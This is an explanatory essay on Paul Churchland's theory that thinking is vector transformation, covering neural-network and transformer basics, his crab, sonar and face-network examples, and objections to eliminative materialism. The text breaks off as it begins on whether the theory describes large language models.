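# Paul Churchland's account of thinking as vector transformation, and whether it describes large neural networks

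## Neural networks, vectors and the older picture of thought

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer a question by turning it into long lists of numbers, changing those lists many times through arithmetic, and converting the last list back into text. If that text correctly solves a hard problem, is the change from one list to the next itself the reasoning?

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued from 1986 on, decades before large language models existed, that brains think by transforming vectors. Matthew J. Brown, who wrote his dissertation under Churchland, applied this account to language models in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). If Churchland is right, Brown wrote, "reasoning just is the transformation of vectors in a high-dimensional activation space". Other philosophers think that reasoning needs something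 more like sentences and rules, and some doubt that the numbers inside a network represent anything.

### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, loosely analogous to nerve cells, and the connections between them. Each unit has an activation, a number that represents how active it is at a given moment. The units form an input layer that receives the data, an output layer that holds the result, and usually several hidden layers in between. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly the sending unit affects the receiving one; a negative weight dampens the receiver. Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities using such networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, these abilities must depend mainly on the weights, since the units all compute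 much the same simple function.

A list of numbers in a fixed order is a vector. The list that gives how active each unit in one layer is at one moment is that layer's activation vector. A basic layer computes its activation vector from the one below by the formula

h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the activation vector of the layer below. W is a table of weights, with a row for each unit in the new layer and a column for each unit in the layer below. The product Wx gives each new unit the sum of the incoming activations, each multiplied by its weight. The list b contains a bias for each new unit, a number added to its sum whatever the input. The activation function f then applies a fixed rule to each result (a common choice replaces every negative number with zero), and h is the new activation vector.

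Suppose two units with activations 1 and 2 feed two units above them. The first upper unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, so its sum is 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, which f turns into 0. The second has weights 1 and 1 and no bias, so its sum is 3, which f leaves unchanged. The vector (1, 2) has become (0, 3). This is a vector transformation, the step by which a network's weights turn one activation vector into another. Without f, a deep network would gain nothing from its depth, because any number of layers that only multiply and add in this way can be replaced by a single layer.

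The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. In the most common kind of training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and computes a loss, a number measuring how far off the output was. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, layer by layer from the output backwards, which way to adjust each weight to make the loss slightly smaller. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to read English text aloud, produced noise at first, then something like babbling, and by the end of training a fairly good pronunciation, even of text it had not been trained on.

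### Vectors as points in a space

Two numbers specify a point on a map, three specify a point in a room, and a list of n numbers specifies a point in a space of n dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space when n is in the thousands, but the formulas of ordinary geometry still apply. A layer's activation space contains all the layer's possible activation vectors and has one dimension for each unit. Churchland also calls it a "state space".

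The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) the differences are 3 and 4, so the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. To compare directions, one draws an arrow from the origin to each point and measures the angle between the arrows, usually by its cosine. The cosine is the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, so the two points have the same direction even though they are 5 apart. Whether two states of a network are "similar" therefore depends on the measure.

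The standard illustration uses words. A network that learns to predict words from their neighbours ends up with a vector for each word. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a primer for philosophers, give the example of "age" and "epoch", whose vectors point in similar directions, while the vector for "coffee" points elsewhere. The differences between vectors can matter too. In such spaces king + woman − man lands near queen, because the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen". *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) gives what it describes as a sketchy explanation of why learning to predict has this effect. Sorting words into classes of similar ones helps a network continue a text correctly, and a network with few dimensions to spare has to group their vectors accordingly.

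An obvious defect of these early word vectors was that "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money.

### How a transformer produces text

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented the transformer, a design that adjusts each word's vector to its context. It was built for machine translation and has since become the dominant design for language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the dimensions of its models, so this section uses the dimensions of V4-Pro, from the report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

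The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". V4-Pro has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector that the network learned in training. In V4-Pro, an embedding is 7,168 numbers long. The program must also supply information about word order, because the rest of the design would otherwise ignore it. The 2017 version added a second vector, computed from the token's position, to each embedding.

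Next comes attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the network computes three others, by multiplying it with three learned tables: a query, a key and a value. A query works somewhat like a search term, a key like the label on a folder, and a value like the folder's contents. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked up as the rows of Q, K and V, the operation is

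softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which gives one score for each pair of tokens. Dot products tend to grow with d, the number of entries in each key, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that very large scores would hamper training. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting more weight. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values. In a model that generates text, a mask blocks all scores for later tokens, so each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

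Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A large weight between "it" and "class" would carry information about the class into the vector for "it". A transformer runs many such operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own learned tables. The 2017 model had 8 heads per layer, and V4-Pro has 128. A transformer computes its attention weights from the text being processed, whereas W in the simple layer described above is the same for every input.

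After attention, each token's vector goes separately through a small feed-forward network, which is the formula f(Wx + b) followed by one more multiplication and addition. In the 2017 model, this network expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reduced it to 512 again. Attention and the feed-forward network together make one layer. The transformer adds the output of each to the token's existing vector, so the vector accumulates changes from layer to layer. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and the newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40.

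Real models are more complicated than this picture. V4-Pro still computes entirely by arithmetic on vectors, but it passes a state four vectors wide from layer to layer. It also splits its feed-forward networks into hundreds of "experts" and uses only a few for each token, so 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights take part at each step.

After the final layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Most of the probability should fall on "be" if the text so far is "To be or not to". The program samples a token (draws one at random according to the probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A 500-token answer takes about 500 runs. Many current models first write a chain of thought, intermediate working that becomes part of the input for the answer.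 The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the text and the activations change.

Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text (33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro), and the loss is high whenever it gave the actual next token a low probability. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. In post-training, developers adapt it for use by training it further on example prompts paired with good responses, and often on human preferences. People rank several responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make responses that the second model scores highly more likely. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trained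 a single model to reproduce their behaviour.

### Propositions, symbols and rules

Philosophers and psychologists had long described thinking in different terms. People explain one another's behavior by citing beliefs and desires. For example, Anna took an umbrella because she believed that it was raining and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology. On the usual analysis, a belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is what a "that" clause expresses and is either true or false. If Anna believes that it will rain and a farmer hopes that it will, they have different attitudes to the same proposition.

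The classical computational theory of mind adds a mechanism. Rescorla (2015), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, reports that the idea of the mind as a computational system was central to cognitive science in the 1960s and 1970s and was orthodox for many years. The theory modeled the mind on the Turing machine, an abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine reads symbols from a finite alphabet, one at a time. A table of instructions determines what it does next based only on the symbol in front of it and its current state, so no step requires insight.

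Inference fits this scheme well. A machine with "P" and "if P then Q" in its memory can apply a rule for writing down "Q" by checking only the shapes of the symbols, not their meanings. Yet if the first two sentences are true, the third will be true as well. On the classical picture, the mind likewise stores beliefs as strings of symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. The best-known version is the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking operates on inner representations built from reusable parts according to a syntax.

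A symbol either is a "P" or is not, while two activation vectors can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. A network also contains no list of rules. The two pictures may still be compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some connectionists think the brain is a neural network that implements a symbol processor, much as transistors implement a word processor. Others want to drop the symbols altogether.

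### Vehicle, content and error

In both pictures, inner states represent things. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The vehicle of a street map is ink on paper, and its content is the layout of a town. In a network, the natural candidates for vehicles are activation vectors or patterns within them. In NETtalk, for instance, vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern across all the hidden units, rather than a single unit of their own.

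Explaining what gives a vehicle its content is much harder. Millière and Buckner find two conditions at the centre of most naturalistic theories, which try to explain content without taking meaning for granted. The vehicle must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. Neither condition alone explains how a representation can be wrong. For example, a nerve cell in a frog might fire at flies and occasionally at bees. If the cell represents whatever makes it fire, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Counting its response to a bee as an error requires a standard for what the cell is supposed to respond to. Many theorists look for that standard in a history of selection, by evolution or by learning.

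A representation is an inner state that is about something, can be wrong about it, and explains behaviour because of what it is about. A correlation between numbers in a network and a feature of the world is not enough, because smoke correlates with fire but cannot be wrong about it.

### Paul Churchland

Churchland, born in Vancouver in 1942, took his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh under Wilfrid Sellars, who had treated everyday talk about thoughts, or folk psychology, as something like a theory. Keeley (2012), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a volume on Churchland, stresses that Churchland's views did not develop in isolation. There is a clear link to Sellars, because if folk psychology is a theory, it can be false. Churchland taught in Manitoba for fifteen years and moved in 1984 to the University of California, San Diego, where he often worked with his wife, the philosopher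 Patricia Churchland.

Churchland was already known for eliminative materialism when he turned to neural networks. Collapse's *Demons Get Out!*, an interview with him, quotes his 1981 statement of the thesis, that our everyday conception of the mind is "a radically false theory" and that a completed neuroscience will displace it. This left open what should replace beliefs and inferences. From about 1986, as Brown recounts on the Blog of the APA, Churchland looked for the answer in the artificial neural networks that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others were building.

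## Churchland's account: thinking as the transformation of vectors

Churchland published the first full version of his theory in *Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology* (1986), in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The paper made him what Laakso and Cottrell (2012), in *Churchland on Connectionism*, call the "Ambassador of Connectionism to Philosophy". It dealt mostly with sensing and moving. He later extended the theory to concepts and scientific explanation in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), to consciousness and social life in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995), and to learning over lifetimes and generations in *Plato's Camera* (2012).

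In *Representation and high-speed computation in neural networks*, Churchland (1990) revisited the ideas of the 1986 paper for readers in artificial intelligence. His basic claim was that the brain represents a state of affairs by occupying a position in a state space, and computes by transforming positions in one such space into positions in another. He added that the brain might also process information in other ways.

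### From eye angles to arm angles

Churchland started with movement because he thought the evolution of cognition began with the coordination of senses and muscles. His main example in the 1990 chapter is an imaginary crab with two swivelling eyes and one jointed arm. When both eyes point at a piece of food, the two eye angles determine where the food is. To grasp it, the crab needs two arm angles, at the shoulder and elbow. A pair of eye angles is a point in a two-dimensional sensory space, and a pair of arm angles is a point in a two-dimensional motor space. The crab therefore needs a function that maps each point in the sensory space to a suitable point in the motor space.

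The function is messy. Put the shoulder at (0, 0) and the eyes at (−4, 0) and (4, 0), and measure the left eye's angle α and the right eye's angle β anticlockwise from the rightward horizontal. The two lines of sight then cross at the point (a, b), where

a = −4(tan α + tan β)/(tan α − tan β)

b = −8(tan α · tan β)/(tan α − tan β)

The upper arm and the forearm are each 7 units long, so the elbow must lie 7 units from both the shoulder and the food. Further trigonometry gives the arm angles. For food straight ahead of the crab, the angles are as follows, where a bend of 0° is a straight arm and 180° is an arm folded flat.

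| Distance of food | Left eye | Right eye | Upper arm | Bend at elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.0° | 135.0° | 16.6° | 146.8° |
| 8 | 63.4° | 116.6° | 34.8° | 110.3° |
| 12 | 71.6° | 108.4° | 59.0° | 62.0° |

When the food moves from 4 units away to 8, each eye turns by about 18°, and so does the upper arm. When it moves from 8 to 12, each eye turns by only 8° but the upper arm turns by 24°. Plotting the arm position for each point on a grid of eye positions keeps neighbouring points next to each other, but stretches some parts of the grid and shrinks others. Churchland found this picture much more revealing than the algebra, because it suggests how nerve tissue could find the right arm position without trigonometry.

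Churchland described an arrangement of nerve fibres that he called a "state-space sandwich". The upper sheet is a grid of eye positions, stretched and squeezed so that each one lies above the matching arm position in a regular grid below. Short vertical fibres join each crossing in the upper sheet to the nearest crossing in the lower one, so activity at a point in the upper sheet travels straight down and moves the arm to the matching position. Because the signal passes through only one step, Churchland estimated that a crab-sized animal would respond in under 10 milliseconds, while his computer needed twenty times as long to calculate the movement. A small injury would spoil only some of the movements. The crab would be clumsiest where the upper grid is most distorted, because a small error in the eyes there produces a large error in the arm.

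Real brains contain at least one structure like this. The superior colliculus, a layered part of the midbrain, controls the reflex that makes the eyes jump towards a sudden flash or movement. Its top layer is a map of the retina and its deepest layer is a map of eye movements, and the two maps line up. Churchland reported that electrically stimulating a point in the deepest layer makes the eyes jump to the place that the retinal cell directly above it had been registering. He warned that in mammals this is only the core of a larger and subtler system. He extended the account to thought by conjecturing that the cerebral cortex works on the same plan, but he admitted that he could not name one cortical area known to work this way.

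Two flat sheets can only handle spaces of two dimensions, and a limb with many muscles needs far more. For these cases Churchland took over a proposal by the neuroscientists Andras Pellionisz and Rodolfo Llinás about the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. In the cerebellum, large numbers of parallel fibres run across the branches of output cells called Purkinje cells. Suppose that four fibres carry the activities a, b, c and d. A Purkinje cell that receives them through connections of strengths p₁ to p₄ adds up the products and responds with

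x = ap₁ + bp₂ + cp₃ + dp₄

Two more cells with other connection strengths output y and z, turning the vector (a, b, c, d) into (x, y, z). An artificial layer does the same when it multiplies its input by the matrix W, whose numbers correspond to the connection strengths. There can be thousands of fibres and cells, the connections need not be simple multipliers, and the brain can change what the array computes by changing the strengths. Churchland cited backpropagation as proof that arrays of this general kind can learn useful strengths.

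### Tastes, faces and movements as positions

The crab's spaces have obvious axes, since each axis stands for the angle of an eye or a joint. Churchland thought the brain uses the same format for things not usually considered spatial, and he took taste as the simplest case. In the model he used, the tongue has four kinds of receptor, for sweet, sour, salty and bitter, so any taste is a point in a four-dimensional space. A sweet taste has a high value on one axis and low values on the others. Two tastes seem alike when their points lie close together. If a person can distinguish ten levels on each axis, the space allows for 10⁴ different tastes.

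A space with only a few dimensions can contain a very large number of distinguishable positions. Churchland guessed that a dog's sense of smell has seven dimensions with thirty distinguishable levels on each, which gives 30⁷, or about 22 billion, different smells, more than enough to tell every person on Earth apart. For human faces he imagined about twenty dimensions, such as the length of the nose and the width of the face. Only five levels on each would give 5²⁰, or roughly 95 trillion, positions. On this account, a photograph of the young Einstein resembles one of the old Einstein because the two faces occupy nearby positions in the viewer's face space.

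A line in a space can also represent something, such as a movement. The angles of a cat's hip, knee and ankle define each posture of its hind leg as a point in a three-dimensional space. A stride is a path through this space, and a gallop is a closed loop that the leg's position follows repeatedly. Churchland called this view of cognition "geometrical", in contrast to a "narrowly syntactic" one. However, his guesses about dimensions and levels were illustrations, and he had no measurements to support them. They show only that a small number of nerve fibres could carry a very large number of distinctions.

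### Concepts as prototype regions

A point can represent one taste or one face, but a concept such as "dog" has to cover many different dogs. Churchland proposes that a concept is a prototype region, a part of an activation space where typical examples of the category land. On this account, perceiving something as a dog means having an activation vector that lands in the dog region. Churchland took the idea of a prototype from the psychology of concepts, as McCauley (1993) explains in *Brainwork*, a review of the 1989 book. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Distance from the centre of a region can represent this difference, whereas a definition of "bird" treats the two alike.

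A layer with two inputs and two units is enough to show the mechanism. Let the weights be

W = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

with no bias, and let f replace negative values with 0. Suppose that training has left typical members of category A at (1.5, 0) and typical members of category B at (0, 1.5). The input (0.9, 0.2) gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 for the upper unit and −0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.5 for the lower one, which f turns into 0. The result, (1.6, 0), is 0.1 from A's prototype and about 2.19 from B's, so the layer has classified the input as an A. An input of (0.5, 0.5) remains (0.5, 0.5), which is about 1.12 from both prototypes and therefore ambiguous.

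The layer only multiplied, added and set negative values to zero. It did not apply a rule of the form "if the left input is high, it is an A", although one could write a rule that describes its behaviour. In Churchland's view, the network's knowledge of the two categories consists in its weights.

### The sonar network

Churchland's stock example of a network that acquires such regions is one that Gorman and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell underwater mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. The "mine" was a metal cylinder. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that accompany the data, describes the study. It used 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks, recorded from various angles. The networks received each echo as 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band. They had 60 input units, one hidden layer of up to 24 units, and 2 output units, one for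 the cylinder and one for the rock. Gorman and Sejnowski trained each network by backpropagation, with 300 passes through the training echoes.

They tested the networks in two ways. In one series, they divided the echoes at random into 13 groups, trained on 12 and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. In the other, they split the echoes into two halves of 104 and made sure both contained every kind of echo. The table gives the share of new echoes that the networks classified correctly.

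| Hidden units | Random groups | Balanced halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 84.5% | 89.2% |

Three trained human listeners scored between 88% and 97%, although they may have heard details in the original sound that the 60 numbers leave out.

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, Churchland wrote that training divides the hidden layer's activation space into a region for mines and a region for rocks, each with a smaller area for typical cases. Nobody had given the network a definition of a mine echo. Performance on the balanced halves improved from 73.1% without a hidden layer to 90.4% with one, which indicates that the layer helps a good deal, because without it the network can only weigh the 60 input numbers directly.

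Gorman and Sejnowski also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all the training examples and gives each new echo the label of the most similar one. It was right 82.7% of the time, so simple distance between the raw inputs accounts for much of the network's success, and the hidden layer's rearrangement of the space adds the rest. The network's results were also uneven across the random groups, apparently because some test groups contained echoes from angles that were rare in training. This fits the idea of prototype regions, since a network of this kind should do badly on cases that are far from all its training examples. It also means that the 90% score measures performance on familiar kinds of echo.

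### The face network

The trainers had chosen the categories of mine and rock in advance, but Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist at Churchland's university, built networks that received no categories during the main part of their training. In *EMPATH*, Cottrell and Metcalfe (1990) used 160 photographs of students, ten women and ten men, who each acted out eight emotions. The network had 4,096 input units, one for each pixel of a 64-by-64 image, followed by 40 hidden units and 4,096 output units. It was trained to reproduce the input image as its output. Because everything had to pass through the 40 hidden units, the network had to find a compressed description of faces. Nobody needed to label the photographs, because each one was its own correct answer. The trained network reproduced them with an error of about 12 grey levels per pixel.

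Cottrell and Metcalfe then used the 40-number hidden vectors as inputs for further networks, which they trained with labels. A network without a hidden layer learned to name the person correctly in 99% of the photographs, and its only mistake was to take one woman for another. It gave the person's sex correctly every time. Emotions were harder for another network, which had 20 hidden units. It learned the positive ones more easily than the negative ones, which the students had acted poorly. On 40 photographs of five new people, its performance got worse as training went on.

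Isaac (2014), in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*, calls a network that compresses pictures of faces one of Churchland's favourite examples. Its hidden layer placed male and female faces in separate regions and grouped the pictures of each individual together, although the network received no labels for name or sex. Churchland concluded that a network can find real categories in the world just by learning to represent its inputs compactly.

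The perfect score for sex is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. If the eight photographs of each student lie close together, the 160 photographs form only 20 clusters in a space of 40 dimensions. A flat boundary in a space that large can normally divide 20 points into any two groups, so a network trained on an arbitrary division of the 20 students might have done just as well. The score for identity is stronger evidence, because it requires each student's photographs to stay together across eight expressions.

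The hidden units of Cottrell's network responded to the whole face at once, whereas Churchland had guessed that the axes of face space would stand for features such as nose length. Cottrell and Metcalfe named these whole-face features "holons". The weights leading to a single unit looked to them something like random noise. Although regions of the space were meaningful, no one could put into words what an individual axis meant.

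### Inference as vector completion

Cottrell had earlier found that the same kind of network could restore noisy or partial images. Producing a full, familiar pattern from such input is called vector completion, and Churchland made it his model of inference.

If the two-unit layer's second input goes missing, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.9, 0). The layer turns this into (1.8, 0), which is still only 0.3 from A's prototype and about 2.34 from B's. This is enough to recognise the category, but to complete the input, the network needs a further step that turns any state near A's prototype into a typical A input, such as (0.9, 0.3), which the weights transform into exactly (1.5, 0). The network would then fill in the missing input with the typical value, 0.3, rather than the true value, 0.2.

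Completion can also go wrong. If the first input is missing, the layer receives (0, 0.2) and produces (0, 0.4). This output is 1.1 from B's prototype and about 1.55 from A's, so the network would complete an A as a B.

Philosophers use the word abduction for inference from some observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. For example, a doctor who sees a child with a fever and a certain rash infers measles. On the older account, the doctor considers several hypotheses, works out what would follow from each and accepts the one that fits best. On Churchland's account, the rash and the fever activate the doctor's measles prototype, which includes much that the doctor has not observed, such as that the child is contagious and will probably develop a cough. This additional information comes from the weights, which earlier cases have shaped. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, Churchland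 held that understanding an explanation just is the activation of a prototype rich in such information, and he applied the model to very different kinds of explanation.

This account explains why recognition is so fast and why experts often cannot say how they reached a diagnosis. It fits less well when the doctor has two plausible diagnoses and orders a test to decide between them. Activating the nearest prototype takes one step, but comparing two hypotheses takes several, with the result of each affecting the next. A network that passes signals in only one direction cannot do this.

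### Feedback, context and sequence

Churchland's answer was recurrent connections, which lead from later layers back to earlier ones or from a layer back to itself. A simple recurrent layer computes its state at time t by the formula

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is the layer's own previous state and U is a table of weights for the feedback. The same input can now have different effects on different occasions.

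If the input is the ambiguous (0.5, 0.5) and the feedback adds half of the previous state, a layer that was at (1.5, 0) after recognising a typical A moves to (0.5 + 0.75, 0.5 + 0) = (1.25, 0.5). This new state is about 0.56 from A's prototype and 1.60 from B's. If the layer has just recognised a typical B, the two distances are swapped. Similarly, a blurred word is easier to recognise in the middle of a sentence than alone.

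A recurrent layer can also keep changing when its input stays the same, because each state produces the next. Its activity then follows a path through activation space. If the path closes into a loop, like that of the cat's leg, the network produces a rhythm. An open path could be a melody, a planned movement or a train of thought. For Churchland, such a path is the counterpart of a chain of inferences.

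Recurrence plays a large part in Churchland's later work. In the opening essay of *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), he argued that consciousness itself depends on the dynamics of highly recurrent networks. He was arguing against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had explained human consciousness by a serial, discursive style of processing that people acquire through culture, like a program installed on the brain. Churchland replied that the relevant structures are widespread among animals, so animals without any such program are conscious too. The disagreement is a version of the one about reasoning, since Churchland thought the important machinery was in place before language arrived, while Dennett thought something like a stream of language had reorganised the human mind.

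### Three levels of learning

Churchland's theory always had a slow part and a fast part, since weights change over months and years while activations change in fractions of a second. *Plato's Camera* built a theory of knowledge on this difference. The title compares the brain to a camera that photographs the lasting structure of the world instead of a passing scene. Saitō, in a Japanese review, counts the book's division of learning into three levels and its treatment of conceptual frameworks as maps among its new ideas.

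Churchland (2012) calls the first level "Slow and Structural" learning. Experience gradually adjusts the connections between nerve cells until an activation space has become a map of some domain, such as faces, colours or the ways that objects move. He first explains this by error correction, as in backpropagation, and then by a mechanism easier to find in brains, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. Isaac describes the concepts on these maps as "basins of attraction". In a recurrent network, a basin is a region from which activity moves towards one stable pattern, as water runs to the lowest point of a valley. On this view, the basin that constitutes a concept also allows the network to complete a partial input.

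At the second level, "Fast and Dynamical" learning, a person applies an old map to a new subject. For example, people had long known how stones fall and how thrown objects curve towards the ground, and Newton came to see the moon as another falling object, one that moves sideways fast enough to keep missing the Earth. This step doesn't require years of weight change. Recurrent connections alter how the brain processes what it knows about the moon, and the resulting activity falls in a region previously used for projectiles. Churchland thought much theoretical progress in science happened this way. He held that a scientist's theory is itself a neural map, usually too complicated for the scientist to put fully into sentences, and that it deserves acceptance if it keeps producing expectations that later observations confirm.

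Language comes in at the third level, which covers culture and collective learning. A society uses speech, writing, schools and scientific institutions to preserve, spread and criticise what its members have learned. Churchland saw language as a means of regulating and passing on the results of thought. He did not regard it as the medium of thought, since animals without language learn at the first level and brains were making maps long before anyone spoke. A teacher who says "think of the moon as falling" directs the student to a map the student already has.

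Some ordinary knowledge is hard to fit into this scheme. A person who hears once where a friend keeps the spare key can use the fact for years. Learning by repeated small adjustments seems too slow to explain this, and the person has not applied an old map to a new domain. Language delivered the fact in this case, but a jay can remember where it buried a nut without language. Such a memory seems to be a structure with reusable parts, because it connects a particular thing with a particular place, and both can appear in many other memories. Isaac adds that the book relies heavily on network research from the late 1980s and early 1990s and discusses little newer work.

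### Why Churchland gave up on folk psychology

Churchland's eliminative materialism, as *Reduction as Cognitive Strategy* (2012) presents it, predicts that a new theory will replace folk psychology, not reduce it to facts about the nervous system. Light did not cease to exist when physicists explained optics through electromagnetism, as Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) point out in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*. By contrast, the modern theory of combustion led chemists to conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, had never existed. Paul Churchland expected most of folk psychology to be rejected as phlogiston was.

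McCauley finds three main complaints against folk psychology in the 1989 book. The first is that it explains little about sleep, memory, mental illness, imagination or differences in intelligence. The second is that, as a basis for research, it has a history of "retreat, infertility, and decadence". The third is that it has few connections with the other sciences that study behaviour, especially neuroscience. None of these complaints depends on neural networks, and a defender of folk psychology can answer that people never meant talk of beliefs and desires to explain sleep.

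Neural networks gave Churchland an alternative to the theory he had criticized, which explains thinking in terms of beliefs and inferences. People will keep using even a poor theory if it has no competitor. In his account, the weights hold what a person knows, activation vectors represent the current situation, and thinking transforms these vectors to get from one representation to the next. The same account covers babies, animals and practical skills such as riding a bicycle, where analysing knowledge as justified true belief helps little. It also explains why brain damage and ageing usually make people's thinking gradually worse, whereas a person who stored knowledge as a list of sentences might be expected to lose them one at a time.

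He applied the same idea to the puzzle of tacit belief. Most adults believe that no elephant weighs less than a teacup, though few have ever thought about it. If beliefs are stored sentences, the mind must either store endless sentences like this one or derive them when needed. Churchland compared the mind to a hologram, which shows a different picture from every angle without storing each picture separately. A belief would then be a "slice" through a deeper body of information. Beliefs would usually agree with one another because they are slices of the same information, so the mind would not have to check each new sentence against the old ones.

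The comparison does not obviously support elimination. A view of a hologram from the left is real, and so is a slice. If statements about Anna's beliefs describe slices of what her brain contains, many of them may be true. Churchland's conclusion follows only if folk psychology requires beliefs to be separate items in the head that are structured like sentences and individually cause behaviour. Friends who cite Anna's beliefs to explain why she has an umbrella may have no opinion about whether beliefs are like that.

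Another reason for doubt is that, as McCauley observes, the networks' activation spaces often divide along familiar lines, such as the distinction between vowels and consonants. Churchland conceded that two people react to the world in similar ways because their activation spaces have similar partitions, even if their connections differ. This brings the account closer to reducing ordinary concepts than to replacing them. Churchland replied that the partitions are only part of the explanation. Two networks with nearly identical partitions can respond differently to new examples and go on to learn different things, and only their weights, for which folk psychology has no terms, explain why.

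Some critics went further and called the position self-defeating. They argued that to assert something is to express a belief, so if there are no beliefs, Churchland could not have asserted that there are none. Churchland replied that this objection assumes a theory of meaning that belongs to folk psychology, the theory in dispute. A better account of the brain might bring with it a better account of assertion. This reply blocks the charge of contradiction, but he still needed to provide that account. His own proposal was state-space semantics, on which a state gets its meaning from its position relative to other states in an activation space.

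### Three readings of the claim

"Reasoning is vector transformation" can be read as a claim about hardware, describing what physically happens when a brain or an artificial network reasons. The claim is true of artificial networks by construction. Churchland's best evidence that it is true of brains came from the superior colliculus and the cerebellum. On this reading the claim settles very little, because a supporter of the language of thought can accept all of it and reply that the vectors might still implement symbols.

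The same words can also express a view about explanation, that regions, distances and trajectories in activation spaces explain thinking better than sentences and rules do. This claim is riskier because one can check its consequences. Mistakes should occur mostly between neighbouring regions, missing information should tend to be filled in with typical values, and damage should lower performance gradually. Sentences could still roughly describe thinking, especially slow and explicit reasoning. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski likewise expected a chain of explanations from networks down to single cells, in which no single level explains everything. Most of Paul Churchland's detailed arguments support this reading, although McCauley's discussion shows that he wavered on whether the partitions or the weights explain thinking better.

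On the strongest reading, reasoning is the transformation of vectors and nothing else, so there are no inner sentences for psychologists to discover. Churchland came close to this view in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*, which Marcus (2001) quotes in *The Algebraic Mind* as holding that the basic units of cognition have nothing "essential to do with sentences and propositions". Brown's statement that reasoning "just is" the transformation of vectors also has the form of an identity claim.

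However, identifying thinking with vector transformation would not by itself show that sentences play no role in thinking, just as identifying water with H₂O does not show that there is no water. Even if inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" is a vector transformation, the vectors might contain parts that correspond to "P" and "Q", and the inference might depend on those parts. To rule this out, Churchland would have to claim that the vectors have no such structure, or that the structure does not affect the transformation. He also needs to say which transformations count as reasoning, since the crab transforms eye angles into arm angles but does not reason.

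In places, Churchland claims less than the strongest reading of his account. In the 1990 chapter he imagined a space in which all grammatical English sentences lie on one surface and the logical relations between them appear as spatial relations. He thought this might replace the usual theory of grammar, or might reduce that theory, so that sentence structure would survive in geometrical form. "I do not know how to do this, of course," he added. In *Plato's Camera* he later described public language as regulating thought, and a person who checks a proof line by line on paper depends on sentences.

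## The case that the account describes language models

Churchland's favourite examples were small networks trained on echoes or photographs. Brown argued on the Blog of the APA in April 2026 that Churchland's theory also applies to large language models, and that anyone asking whether these models think should start from it.

### Brown's argument

Churchland meant his theory to describe brains, but he worked out its main ideas on artificial networks, which he considered the best available model of the brain. The theory can therefore be right about the networks even if it turns out to be wrong about brains, so Brown does not have to show that a language model resembles a brain.

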